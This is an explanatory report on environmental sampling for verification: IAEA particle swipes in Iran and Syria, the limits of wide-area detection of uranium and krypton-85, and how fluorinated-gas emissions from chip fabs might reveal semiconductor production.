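Iran's admission settled whether it had carried out undeclared enrichment. In July 2004, inspectors found physical support for its account when they recovered about 650 grams of uranium from the dismantled Kalaye equipment. The tests had consumed 1.9 kilograms of UF6, which contains about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, so the inspectors had recovered roughly half.

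The undeclared test that Iran had admitted did not explain the HEU. A test that reached 1.2 per cent would leave particles enriched to 1.2 per cent or less, and some particles at Kalaye and Natanz were enriched far above that. The IAEA still had to find out whether there had been another undeclared activity.

### When a sample fits a false story

Two smaller episodes from the same investigation show how easily a correct measurement can mislead.

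Iran had said that the UF6 cylinders leaked while in storage under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor. Inspectors took samples there in August 2003 and found UF6 residue. The residue was misleading evidence for the leak, since the missing gas had gone into centrifuges at Kalaye, as Iran later admitted. Iran then attributed the contamination to other bottles, filled during its own conversion experiments. The IAEA rejected that explanation too as technically implausible, and the origin of the uranium remained unexplained.

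In December 2003, inspectors found two undeclared mass spectrometers at Karaj, west of Tehran. Iran acknowledged using them to measure enriched uranium samples from its laser programme, but the IAEA swiped the instruments and found no uranium particles. A negative result, even from the right equipment, therefore cannot establish that no uranium work took place there.

Sampling gave a more useful answer at Lashkar Ab'ad, Iran's pilot plant for laser enrichment, where the IAEA had a specific claim to test and access to the equipment. Iran declared that it had enriched uranium to 0.8 per cent there. It had dismantled the equipment in May 2003, three months before it let inspectors visit, but the inspectors later examined samples and metal parts from the vacuum chamber. The IAEA's September 2004 report gives the measured level as 0.99 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.24. That was consistent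 with Iran's figure and gave no sign of enrichment near weapons grade.

### Made in Iran or brought in on parts

The IAEA had to choose between two main explanations for the HEU, and each implied a different pattern of dust. If imported parts had carried the HEU into Iran, it should be most common on those parts and wherever workers had handled them, and it should resemble uranium from the supplier's plants. If Iran had secretly produced the HEU itself, inspectors would expect to find depleted uranium as well, and would not expect the HEU to particularly resemble a foreign product.

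The IAEA had already settled an easier dispute of this kind. Samples from radiation-shielded cells at two Tehran facilities contained depleted uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran suggested that some of it might have come from shielded containers sent from other countries. The IAEA compared the Tehran samples with environmental samples it had from those countries and agreed that the containers could be the source. At first it had no such samples for the centrifuge parts, and Iran maintained that it did not know where the parts had been made.

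By November 2004, inspectors had collected about 300 samples from Natanz, Kalaye and the other places where Iran said that its staff had made, processed or stored centrifuge parts. Several results favoured contamination from abroad:

- Many particles enriched to about 54 per cent lay on imported components and on rotors that Iran had assembled from them.
- Many enriched particles contained uranium-236, a sign of recycled reactor fuel, whereas the gas that Iran had imported in 1991 was natural.
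- Imported parts and the Kalaye workshop carried uranium enriched to as much as 70 per cent but almost no depleted uranium.

The scarcity of depleted uranium is evidence against enrichment at the workshop. A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves tails at 0.25 per cent uranium-235 produces about 115 kilograms of depleted uranium for each kilogram it enriches to 54 per cent. A workshop that had enriched uranium to that level would probably have some depleted uranium in its dust. The argument is weaker if the operator started with uranium already enriched by someone else, since the leftovers may then still contain a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

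Other results fitted Iran's account badly. Domestic parts carried mostly LEU, while imported parts carried both LEU and HEU. If the imported parts had contaminated the domestic ones, one might expect both to carry the same mixture. The dust at Natanz also differed from the dust at Kalaye, although Iran blamed imported parts in both cases. It was also not obvious how particles enriched to 54 per cent had got from the surface of a component into the chemical traps of a plant that had never run.

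Particles enriched to about 36 per cent were the hardest to explain as general contamination from a shipment of parts. They were found mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that had once stood in the workshop, and they outnumbered the particles of other enrichments there. The IAEA thought both the room and the machines held more than trace amounts. General contamination would not obviously be concentrated in one room and at one level of enrichment.

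Inspectors thought workers might have made the domestic parts in fairly clean conditions and then checked them on the same quality-control equipment as the imported ones, which could have passed on some of the dust. The IAEA also modelled the enrichment process in a possible country of origin and compared the results with the particles. By late 2004 it judged that the evidence tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement about much of the contamination. It was still considering whether some had come from undeclared enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of enriched uranium, or contaminated equipment from suppliers it did not yet know about.

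### The parts from Pakistan

The obvious next step was to examine similar parts at their source. Most of the imported components came from Pakistan, which the IAEA's written reports called only "the State" and whose centrifuge technology had reached Iran through a clandestine supply network. The IAEA and Pakistan had already exchanged results, and Pakistan's figures suggested that some of the HEU in Iran had come from elsewhere. The IAEA wanted to take its own swipes at the relevant sites in Pakistan rather than rely on those figures.

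Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005) reports that Pakistan sent centrifuge components and uranium samples to the IAEA in Vienna by air that May. IAEA analysts could then compare the particles on these components with those from Iran, looking for the same enrichment levels and similar amounts of uranium-236.

Testing parts sent by Pakistan was better than relying on Pakistan's figures but not as good as sampling in Pakistan, because inspectors had not chosen the parts or seen where they came from. A close match would still be strong evidence, since unrelated equipment would be unlikely to carry the same unusual mixture of particles. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence, because Pakistan might have sent parts from a different batch or workshop.

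The IAEA also investigated the shipping route. Iran said the components had been in another country for a time in the mid-1990s, and inspectors took samples from warehouses and equipment there. The IAEA's September 2005 report records that a team went back to those locations in January 2005.

In August, a senior Western diplomat told reporters that the tests had traced the HEU to imported equipment, contradicting the US allegation that Iran had made the material itself, according to the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005). The IAEA's conclusion was more cautious. In his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei credited Pakistan's active cooperation and said the results tended, on balance, to support the foreign origin of "most of the observed HEU contamination".

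An IAEA document from early 2006 shows that inspectors were still looking for the source of the LEU particles and some of the HEU particles. The LEU was especially hard to trace because Iran had by then admitted to enriching uranium slightly, so the particles could have come from domestic tests, foreign dust, or both.

Radio Farda cited Michael Levi of the Brookings Institution as saying that experts had long attributed the particles of 36 per cent enriched uranium to Russia, because only Russia produced uranium of that type. Pakistan might have bought Russian equipment second-hand and later sold it to Iran. This would explain why the particles did not resemble Pakistan's own product. However, the explanation was inferred from who was known to make such uranium, and nobody had traced a particular machine from Russia to Tehran.

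The comparison with Pakistan therefore removed the main evidence that Iran had made HEU. It could not show that Iran had declared all its enrichment work, because an undeclared experiment might have left no particles, or left them where inspectors had not sampled.

### Demolition, a warehouse and a spike at Fordow

At Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where the defence ministry had run a physics research centre, Iran demolished the buildings rather than renovating them before the IAEA visited in June 2004. Inspectors took soil and vegetation samples, but the more interesting particles came from vacuum equipment once stored there. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that these were enriched to 36 and 54 per cent, the levels already found at Kalaye, and that Iran again blamed the supplier. Equipment can retain particles after a building is demolished, but inspectors can then learn less from them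 about what happened in the building.

A similar problem arose at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israel's prime minister publicly described a warehouse there as a secret nuclear store in September 2018, and the IAEA took samples in February 2019. It found particles of processed natural uranium, and later also reported slightly depleted uranium and LEU containing uranium-236. Iran had no declared nuclear activity at the site, and the IAEA did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that the warehouse had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from an earlier undeclared programme. Particles alone could hardly have supported that conclusion, because dust can spread from other places.

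The IAEA (2011) concluded from samples taken since February 2007 and other checks that Iran had operated the main enrichment plant at Natanz as declared. Iran had also declared that it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, an underground plant near Qom. In January 2023, inspectors found that Iran had connected two cascades there in a way it had not declared, and samples taken the next day contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent.

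That is close to weapons grade, but a few particles may come from a brief surge in enrichment. Iran said that enrichment levels had fluctuated unintentionally while operators were adjusting the process. The IAEA examined the plant's data and found no stock of uranium enriched above 60 per cent. By May it had no further questions about the particles. The swipe had detected a peak that Iran's declaration did not mention, and measurements of the product showed that Iran had not collected uranium at that level.

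### Syria, and access to Iran since the 2025 bombing

The uranium found in Syria was natural, not enriched. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and the IAEA later assessed that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. In 2024, Syria allowed sampling at three other places with suspected links to it. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Syria's new government said it had no information to explain them. If the uranium belonged to the reactor project, it had probably been there for at least seventeen years.

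Inspectors need permission to return to such places, and Iran has been withdrawing it. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended the IAEA's short-notice access to undeclared locations. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but in November 2025 they still could not enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow to take swipe samples.

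In every case except Fordow, where inspectors were already making regular visits, news reports, governments or intelligence agencies first pointed to the place. The state eventually allowed a visit, and the samples gave the IAEA something specific to ask about. How long the inquiry then took depended largely on what else inspectors could examine. At Fordow, they had the plant's records and could measure its uranium, and the inquiry took about four months. For the HEU at Natanz and Kalaye, they needed parts from Pakistan, and more than two years passed between the first results and ElBaradei's qualified conclusion. At Turquzabad, where the containers were gone when inspectors arrived, the inquiry took six years.

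## Sampling the air for uranium far from a plant

In Iran, inspectors usually learned from news reports or intelligence agencies which buildings to swipe. Wide-area environmental sampling would not require such tips. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a large territory and look for traces of a plant whose location they did not know. Nobody has shown that this works for uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant releases very little uranium, the wind dilutes it, and ordinary dust also contains uranium.

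The IAEA's early field trials did little to test sampling far from a plant. They covered 11 countries, but *Environmental Monitoring Safeguards Applications* reports that the teams worked mainly close to nuclear facilities and found on-site swipes, combined with particle analysis, especially powerful. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* noted that the IAEA had sampled water over a wide area in Iraq but had otherwise hardly examined long-range monitoring in places with no existing signs of undeclared work.

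### Looking for the conversion plant instead

In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008), R. Scott Kemp, then at Princeton University, wrote that there was no publicly known way to detect a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away, and proposed looking for the conversion plant that supplies it with UF6. Unlike centrifuges, conversion plants hold the gas above atmospheric pressure, so it leaks outwards.

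A centrifuge plant is useless without UF6. If the IAEA tracked all the UF6 that declared plants made and all that a country imported, a state with a secret enrichment plant would have to buy the gas on the black market or build a secret conversion plant. Finding a secret conversion plant would therefore strongly suggest that the state was also enriching uranium.

But conversion comes before enrichment, so the uranium that escapes has the same isotope ratios as the uranium in soil. Measuring those ratios, which makes swipes so informative, doesn't help tell the two apart. Average rock contains about 1.7 parts per million of uranium, and the wind carries some of it as dust.

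Only the chemical form distinguishes a plant's uranium from the natural uranium in dust, which is usually an oxide. The uranyl fluoride that forms when UF6 meets moist air has no natural source. Kemp expected it to be stable in the atmosphere, though nobody had confirmed this by experiment. Fine particles stay in the air for 4 to 40 days, too briefly for uranyl fluoride to build up worldwide. A declared conversion plant in the same region could still cause confusion, but Kemp assumed there was no such plant.

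### How far the plume would reach

Kemp imagined a conversion plant just large enough to supply the feed for one bomb's worth of uranium a year, or 25 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent. The feed required ranges from 3.7 to 20 tonnes, depending on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its tails. He chose 12.5 tonnes, assuming the state would be shorter of centrifuges than of uranium.

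He based the leak rate on an estimate for an American conversion building of the 1960s, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium for every kilogram it processed. From this he modelled a steady release of 3.8 kilograms of UF6 a year, or about 10 grams a day. He then used a standard atmospheric model and weather records to simulate the plume from an airport in central Texas in January 2003.

After sixteen days, the plume typically contained between 0.1 and 0.001 picograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre of air 200 to 400 kilometres away, and 0.001 picograms or less at 500 to 1,000 kilometres. These figures apply only inside the plume, so a sampler at the same distance in another direction would collect nothing. Kemp chose a fairly favourable example, since the plume spread less far in about 70 per cent of his results.

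A laboratory can measure a picogram of uranium, and at the upper figure ten cubic metres of air would contain a picogram of uranyl fluoride. But the filter would also collect natural uranium in dust. City air holds about 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre. If that dust has the same concentration of uranium as average rock, natural uranium would outweigh the plant's by about 2,000 to one, and bulk analysis could not tell the two apart.

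Analysing single particles would not solve this. Kemp expected small leaks to produce particles 0.05 to 0.08 micrometres across, although other experiments had found larger ones. A particle that small contains less than a thousandth of a picogram of uranium, which is very little to measure even with the instruments used to analyse swipes.

The laboratory would instead need a method that can identify uranyl fluoride as a compound. At 200 to 300 kilometres from the plant, the method would have to detect uranyl fluoride at one part in a billion of the collected dust, and beyond 400 kilometres at one part in ten billion. Desert air can hold ten times as much dust as city air, so the method would have to be another ten times as sensitive there. Many techniques for analysing air reach one part in a billion or better, but Kemp could not name one that would certainly work on such dilute and mixed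 samples. He suggested using fluorescence, since uranyl fluoride dissolved in acid glows green under ultraviolet or blue light.

An accident would be far easier to detect. In Kemp's model of a 200-kilogram UF6 spill, the plume still contained at least 1,000 picograms per cubic metre at 400 to 800 kilometres. But large accidents are too rare for a verifier to rely on. Of about 11,600 cylinders filled at the Sequoyah plant in Oklahoma, only one lost its entire contents, and Kemp's hypothetical plant would fill about one such cylinder a year. Inexperienced workers would probably have more accidents, though nobody knows how many more.

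Kemp concluded that detection might be possible if the leak rate he used was realistic, no declared conversion plant was nearby, and someone developed a suitable laboratory method.

### Measured leaks were much smaller

Two years later, Kemp tested the first of these conditions himself in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (2010), using figures that the operators of three commercial conversion plants had reported. The last column of the table applies each leak rate to the imaginary plant that converts 12.5 tonnes a year.

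| Source of the leak rate | Uranium released per tonne converted | Release from the imaginary plant in a year |
|---|---|---|
| American building, 1960s (assumed in 2008) | 240 g | about 3 kg |
| Metropolis, United States | 16.45 g | about 206 g |
| Port Hope, Canada | 3.65 g | about 46 g |
| Pierrelatte, France | 0.11 g | about 1.4 g |

The French figure is so low partly because that plant carries out only the last step of conversion. Metropolis is probably the best guide to a secret plant. Kemp called it "notoriously leaky" and thought it might resemble a plant in a developing country. Even so, its leak rate is only about a fifteenth of the rate he had assumed. The concentration in the air falls in proportion, so at 200 to 300 kilometres the laboratory would have to detect about 0.07 parts per billion instead of one. A state that wanted to hide its plant could reduce the concentration further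 with good air filters, which remove at least 99.97 per cent of fine particles.

Centrifuge plants leak far less. At Capenhurst in England, where the company Urenco has three, the median release was 0.015 grams of uranium per tonne of separative work. Enriching 25 kilograms of uranium to 90 per cent, enough for a bomb, takes roughly 4 tonnes of separative work. At the Capenhurst rate, a plant that did this once a year would release about 0.06 grams a year. The imaginary conversion plant would release over 3,000 times as much, even at the Metropolis rate.

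Emissions depend heavily on the type of centrifuge. Capenhurst's newest plant released about a thirtieth as much as its oldest for the same work. Another plant on the site released less than half as much as the oldest, even though the oldest filtered its emissions and the other plant did not. Kemp warned against generalising from one site, and a secret plant with poor centrifuges could well leak more than any of these. But it would have to leak tens of thousands of times more than Capenhurst to match the release he modelled in 2008.

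### The IAEA's 1999 study and the cost of a network

The main official study of the subject is *IAEA Use of Wide Area Environmental Sampling in the Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, known as STR-321, which experts from member states completed in 1999. The experts estimated releases from several kinds of nuclear plant and considered whether samplers could detect them. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, gives the study's main findings on plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Air sampling was usually more promising than soil or water sampling. Concentrations in soil were generally too low, and results from water depended heavily on local geography and how the plant disposed of its waste.

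The study also discussed search strategies and flight patterns for collecting samples. Two field trials supported its results, but both took place around reprocessing plants, and its figures for uranium had a weaker basis. The 1960s leak rate that Kemp used in 2008 came from an appendix to STR-321, and he noted in 2010 that nobody had yet published measurements of routine releases from conversion or centrifuge plants.

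Cost is a serious obstacle to any fixed network. Schoeppner reproduces a design for a European network to detect gas from reprocessing, with stations 300 kilometres apart, and considers it prohibitively expensive. A square grid with that spacing needs about 110 stations to cover 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Europe or China. Stations that monitor for nuclear tests cost $1–2 million each to build and $100,000–200,000 a year to run. At those prices, the grid would cost $110–220 million to build and $11–22 million a year to run.

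Stations for detecting uranium would probably need to be closer together because its detectable range is shorter. A network with stations 100 kilometres apart would need about 1,000 of them and cost $1–2 billion. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, similarly warned of "exorbitant costs" and the need for many sampling sites.

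### What the Additional Protocol allows

The model text of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted in May 1997, distinguishes between two kinds of environmental sampling. In location-specific sampling, inspectors collect swipes or samples of air, water, soil or vegetation at or right beside a place the IAEA has named, to check for undeclared work there. In wide-area sampling, they would collect samples at a set of places to draw conclusions about a whole region.

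States with a protocol in force have already accepted location-specific sampling. The protocol also covers wide-area sampling, under Article 9, but only for future use, as the IAEA has explained. The Board must approve the procedures for wide-area sampling before the IAEA can ask any state for access.

The Board appears never to have given its approval, although the evidence is indirect. In 2018, Schoeppner described approval as a condition still to be met. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reported that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from traces in the environment.

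If the IAEA Board approves wide-area environmental sampling, the U.S. Code's *Notification to Congress of IAEA Board approval of wide-area environmental sampling* requires the president to tell Congress within 30 days which methods the Board has accepted and how well they can detect undeclared work. Even after approval, the Code's *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling* requires the president to report to Congress that sampling proposed for a particular location in the United States is necessary before it can take place there.

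### Work since Kemp's estimates

In a 2016 review, Kemp attributed the lack of a working system to high costs, limited detectors, uncertain signals and easy countermeasures. He thought research could improve the prospects, but expected that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would have to depend on other methods. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list wide-area monitoring among the approaches that experts often consider most promising for verifying nuclear disarmament without on-site access. These judgements are compatible because a verifier who cannot enter a country has few options.

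Laboratory methods have improved. Researchers have used very short laser pulses to make small amounts of uranyl fluoride fluoresce, which begins to meet Kemp's condition of a suitable test. The technique remains expensive, however, and does not solve the problem that the leaks are small.

*Emerging Technologies and Methods in Wide-Area Search for Nuclear Materials* (Sinclair and McCormack, 2026) describes how Canada's nuclear emergency team surveys large areas from the air and the ground with sodium iodide crystals that register gamma rays. This method can locate a strong radioactive source, but it could not distinguish a few grams of uranium scattered across a region from the natural uranium in the ground.

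### Why krypton-85 is easier

Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. It passes through ordinary filters, does not wash out in rain and does not react with anything in the air, so it travels much further than uranium dust. However, because its half-life is 10.8 years, the gas released over decades of reprocessing has built up into a worldwide background. The plume from a small secret plant becomes indistinguishable from this background within a few hundred kilometres.

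Schoeppner proposes taking air samples at random places instead of building a dense network. If the detectable part of a plume covers an area a within a search area A, the chance that at least one of n random samples finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The plume from a plant that separates this much in a month is detectable over about 23,000 square kilometres. The formula gives about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month, for a 90 per cent chance of detection in a search area of 10 million square kilometres. Schoeppner's own estimate is about 50 a day for a region where the background fluctuates moderately. A plant that takes a year to separate the same amount would require about 150 a day, because its weaker plume is detectable over a much smaller area. In Europe, gas from the large French and British plants would make the search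 virtually impossible.

Checking that a known plant has shut down is much more practical. Schoeppner estimates that two or three stations, preferably inside the country and close to the site, would be enough for either Israel's plant at Dimona or North Korea's at Yongbyon. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for Dimona from a year of wind data.

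The same stations could not check how much plutonium a working plant was separating, because the wind and the timing of releases vary too much. For example, samplers 130 kilometres from the German plant at Karlsruhe could detect the separation of 1 kilogram of plutonium a week, but the minimum was 6.3 kilograms at only 60 kilometres from the Japanese plant at Tokai.

Krypton-85 has nevertheless helped to estimate output on a much larger scale. In the 1980s, independent American scientists used its average concentration across the Northern Hemisphere to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made in total. They allowed for decay and subtracted the amount due to known American production. Most of the remainder came from the Soviet Union. They did not need to trace individual plumes, but the method depended on having only two large producers, one with known output.

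## What a chip fab releases into the air

The fluorinated gases from a chip fab travel through the air as easily as krypton-85 and can arrive intact at a monitoring station hundreds of kilometres away. But a fab destroys most of its gas, first in the machines that use it and then in the abatement equipment that treats their exhaust. A small remainder escapes, along with other fluorinated gases that form in the same equipment. The amount released depends as much on how well the plant destroys gas as on how many chips it makes.

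### Why fabs use fluorine

In both etching and chamber cleaning, fluorine atoms from the plasma turn solid silicon or its oxide into silicon tetrafluoride (SiF4), which is a gas:

Si + 4F → SiF4

SiO2 + 4F → SiF4 + O2.

Pure fluorine also works, and some fabs use it to clean chambers, but it is highly toxic and corrosive. Compounds such as CF4 and NF3 are far safer to store because they release their fluorine only when broken apart. Their stability also means that any molecule that passes through the plasma intact and escapes the abatement equipment remains in the atmosphere as a pollutant for centuries or longer.

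Engineers often etch with a gas that contains carbon because it leaves a thin carbon-rich film on the side walls of the hole. The film protects the walls while ions from the plasma strike straight down and keep the floor clear, so the hole gets deeper without getting much wider. In chamber cleaning, a carbon film would add to the residue being removed, so one advantage of NF3 is that it contains no carbon.

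*Electronics Industry Emissions* (Beu, Raoux and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines for national emission inventories, is the standard reference on what fabs emit. It attributes most emissions to gas that the process failed to break down. The rest are by-products, which can include CF4 even if the fab never bought any. By-products can form when fragments of a carbon-containing gas recombine into a different gas, or when fluorine from a carbon-free gas picks up carbon from the film it is removing.

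### Five gases

Fabs use NF3 mainly to clean chambers and, in smaller amounts, for etching. In remote cleaning, a separate plasma source breaks up the NF3 and feeds the fluorine into the chamber, leaving less than 2 per cent of the gas intact. Some machines instead create the plasma inside the chamber, which leaves about 20 per cent intact.

SF6 etches silicon, including deep trenches and holes. Each molecule carries six fluorine atoms and no carbon, so it etches quickly.

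CF4 is a general etching gas for silicon and its compounds. It is the hardest of the five gases to break apart, and about two-thirds of it leaves the chamber unchanged. It is also the most common by-product of the other four.

C2F6 was once a standard gas for cleaning chambers, and some older production lines still use it. More than half of it can remain intact after cleaning, and about a fifth of the weight consumed comes out as CF4.

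The molecule c-C4F8 is a ring of four carbon atoms with two fluorine atoms on each. Its high carbon content helps protect the side walls during etching, which makes it suitable for deep, narrow holes. By-products include CF4, C2F6 and CHF3.

The percentages in the table are by weight of gas consumed and are the default values that Beu and colleagues give for plants using 300-millimetre wafers. The last column gives the usual scientific estimates of how long each gas lasts in the atmosphere.

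| Gas and use | Leaves the chamber unreacted | Becomes CF4 | Share a working abatement device destroys | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF3, remote cleaning | 1.8% | 3.8% | 95% | about 570 |
| SF6, etching | 29% | 3.4% | 95% | about 1,000 to 3,200 |
| CF4, etching | 65% | not applicable | 89% | about 50,000 |
| C2F6, etching | 80% | 21% | 95% | about 10,000 |
| c-C4F8, etching | 18% | 4.6% | 98% | about 3,200 |

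With lifetimes this long, hardly any of the gas breaks down between the fab and a monitoring station, and emissions from past decades are still in the air.

### From gas bought to gas released

A simplified version of the IPCC method gives the annual emission of a gas as

E = C(1 − U)(1 − ad),

where C is the amount of gas consumed, U the fraction used up in the process, a the share of the remaining gas that goes to abatement equipment, and d the fraction destroyed there. By-products need a second term. If B is the weight of by-product formed for each kilogram of gas consumed, then

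E_by-product = CB(1 − ad),

with a and d now referring to the by-product. A plant adds up this term for every gas that forms the by-product.

To find C, a plant adds the year's purchases to its stock of gas at the start of the year, then subtracts its stock at the end and any gas it returned to the supplier. Beu and colleagues assume by default that a returned cylinder is still 10 per cent full, so the returned gas is not trivial.

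Suppose a large fab uses 500 tonnes of NF3 a year, all for remote cleaning, and 98 per cent of it reacts. That leaves 10 tonnes in the exhaust. If all of this passes through equipment that destroys 95 per cent, the fab releases 0.5 tonnes. With the IPCC default of 1.8 per cent unreacted gas, 9 tonnes would remain before abatement and 0.45 tonnes after it.

At the default rate of 3.8 per cent, the same 500 tonnes of NF3 would form 19 tonnes of CF4 as a by-product. Abatement destroys only 89 per cent of CF4, so about 2.1 tonnes would escape, more than four times as much as the NF3. This applies if the films contain carbon, as many insulating layers between a chip's wires do. If a fab uses NF3 only on carbon-free films, the CF4 by-product is counted as zero.

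Small changes in abatement have a large effect on the release of NF3. If a tenth of the exhaust bypasses the equipment, the release rises from 0.5 to 1.45 tonnes. Beu and colleagues' full equation also multiplies ad by the fraction of time that the equipment is working. If that fraction is 95 per cent and all the exhaust is connected, the release almost doubles to 0.98 tonnes. The cleaning method matters even more. If the plasma is inside the chamber and a fifth of the NF3 survives, the plant releases 5 tonnes even with all the exhaust connected.

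A verifier who wants to check a plant's output has to run this calculation backwards. Suppose air measurements show that a plant known to use remote cleaning releases 0.5 tonnes of NF3 a year. The plant could be consuming 500 tonnes a year with full abatement, about 170 tonnes if a tenth of the exhaust bypasses the equipment, or 25 tonnes with no abatement. Even a perfect measurement would leave a twentyfold range of consumption, and the verifier would still have to estimate wafer output from gas consumption.

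A shutdown is simpler because when production stops, C falls to zero and so do the emissions in the equation, whatever the values of U, a and d. But the equation leaves out one source, the evaporation of fluorinated liquids that fabs use to control the temperature of their machines. By Beu and colleagues' averages, a fab loses about 0.17 kilograms of these liquids for each square metre of silicon it processes, compared with 0.15 kilograms of NF3 before abatement. An idle fab that keeps its cooling loops running could go on leaking them, so a verifier should check specifically that emissions of the etching and cleaning gases have stopped.

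### What abatement achieves

Most abatement takes place in local scrubbers, devices connected to one or a few machines. A typical one burns the exhaust with fuel or breaks it up in a plasma. With CF4 and water vapour, the overall reaction is

CF4 + 2H2O → CO2 + 4HF.

Water then washes out the hydrogen fluoride, so much of the fluorine ends up in the plant's wastewater.

The IPCC's default destruction rates are averages from tests under real or representative production conditions, and they assume that the device works as intended. A plant may use them only if the manufacturer certifies that its device can reach the default rate at the highest gas flow the plant will send through it. Otherwise the plant must assume that the device destroys nothing or use a separately tested value. The plant must also install and maintain the device as the manufacturer specifies. A common problem is excess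 nitrogen, which fabs add to protect their vacuum pumps. Some pumps deliver more of it than their gauges show, which can push the total flow above what the scrubber was built to handle.

Electrically heated scrubbers that run below 850 °C do not qualify for the default rate for any gas in the guidelines, while combustion and plasma devices can qualify for all of them.

Burners meant to destroy CF4 can also create it, because remote cleaning leaves plenty of fluorine in the exhaust, which can react with the burner's hydrocarbon fuel. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Mike Czerniak, one of Beu's co-authors, described this as one of two newly identified sources of such gases in chipmaking. The other is the CF4 that forms during chamber cleaning. For burners not certified to avoid the problem, Beu and colleagues assume that 9.3 per cent of the NF3, by weight, becomes CF4. Their formula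 applies this percentage only to the NF3 that left the chamber unreacted, which would add about 0.9 tonnes of CF4 in the example. Yet most of the fluorine comes from the NF3 that did react. Applied to all 500 tonnes, the same percentage would add about 46 tonnes, far more than any other emission in the calculation. The formula may therefore greatly understate the CF4 from a plant whose burners produce it.

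Company claims are hard to compare with these figures. SemiWiki, an industry website, summarises TSMC's sustainability report as showing a 96 per cent reduction in fluorinated greenhouse gases. If that covers everything leaving the machines, it is very high. With the IPCC defaults, a fab could not get above 89 per cent for CF4 or 95 per cent for NF3 and SF6, even if it connected every machine to a scrubber and no scrubber ever stopped. TSMC may have measured better rates at its own plants, or the figure may cover only exhaust that passes through a scrubber. The difference matters because a fab with 96 per cent abatement emits less than half as much as one with 90 per cent.

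*A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environmental chapter of TSMC's sustainability reports, describes in one edition an improvement to the company's electrically heated scrubbers. In an outside test, Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute found that the improved scrubbers removed 90 per cent of the nitrous oxide, another process gas, up from 42 per cent. The IPCC default for that gas is 60 per cent, so an inventory based on it would have overstated the performance of the older scrubbers and understated that of the improved ones.

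Testing every device would be a large job. In 2024 alone, TSMC replaced or added 3,436 local scrubbers. Under the guidelines, a plant that relies on its own measured rates should test at least 5 per cent of its devices each year, which would mean about 170 tests for those scrubbers.

### Older plants and smaller wafers

An older fab can emit much more gas than a modern one for the same consumption, and the difference is largest in chamber cleaning. If a plant making 200-millimetre wafers used 500 tonnes of C2F6 to clean its chambers, the IPCC defaults imply that 275 tonnes would leave the chambers unreacted, along with 105 tonnes of CF4. Remote cleaning with the same weight of NF3 would leave 9 or 10 tonnes unreacted. In Semiconductor Digest's report, Czerniak credits the switch to NF3 with the largest part of the industry's past emission reductions.

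The share of a gas that survives the same process varies with wafer size. In etching, 55 per cent of SF6 survives at plants using wafers of 200 millimetres or less, compared with 29 per cent at plants using 300-millimetre wafers. For c-C4F8, the share is 14 per cent at the plants using smaller wafers and 18 per cent at those using 300-millimetre wafers. These figures are averages over many machines. Beu and colleagues warn that pressure, temperature, plasma power and the make of the machine can change the result, and engineers often adjust a standard recipe to suit a particular chip.

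A fab's age therefore complicates the search for plants that make AI chips. An old plant that makes simple parts for cars may emit a strong plume, while a leading-edge fab with remote cleaning and good scrubbers releases less.

### Logic and memory

The IPCC factors distinguish between wafer sizes and types of process but not between processors and memory. The way each kind of chip is built suggests that their emissions differ. Logic chips, which include AI processors, have many layers of wiring separated by insulators that often contain carbon, so cleaning and etching should form more CF4. DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, stores each bit in a very deep, narrow capacitor. To make 3D NAND, the long-term memory in phones and solid-state drives, the fab deposits a stack of a hundred or more films and etches holes through all of them. Both kinds of memory need long etches with carbon-containing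 gases, and NAND also needs a lot of chamber cleaning because the fab deposits so many films.

*Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, uses company reports to look for the effect of AI on emissions. It adds up the direct emissions of 29 chipmakers in CO2 equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. The total rose from 15.4 million tonnes in 2015 to 27.3 million in 2021, fell to 19.2 million in 2023, and rose again by 7 per cent in 2024. Fluorinated gases make up most direct emissions from chipmaking.

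Interface suggests that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) helped cause the latest rise. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix, which had 51 per cent of the HBM market at the end of 2024, had the largest increase in emissions of any company in the data, from 2.3 to 3.7 million tonnes. Samsung, with 40 per cent, also reported a notable rise. Micron had only 9 per cent, and its emissions barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

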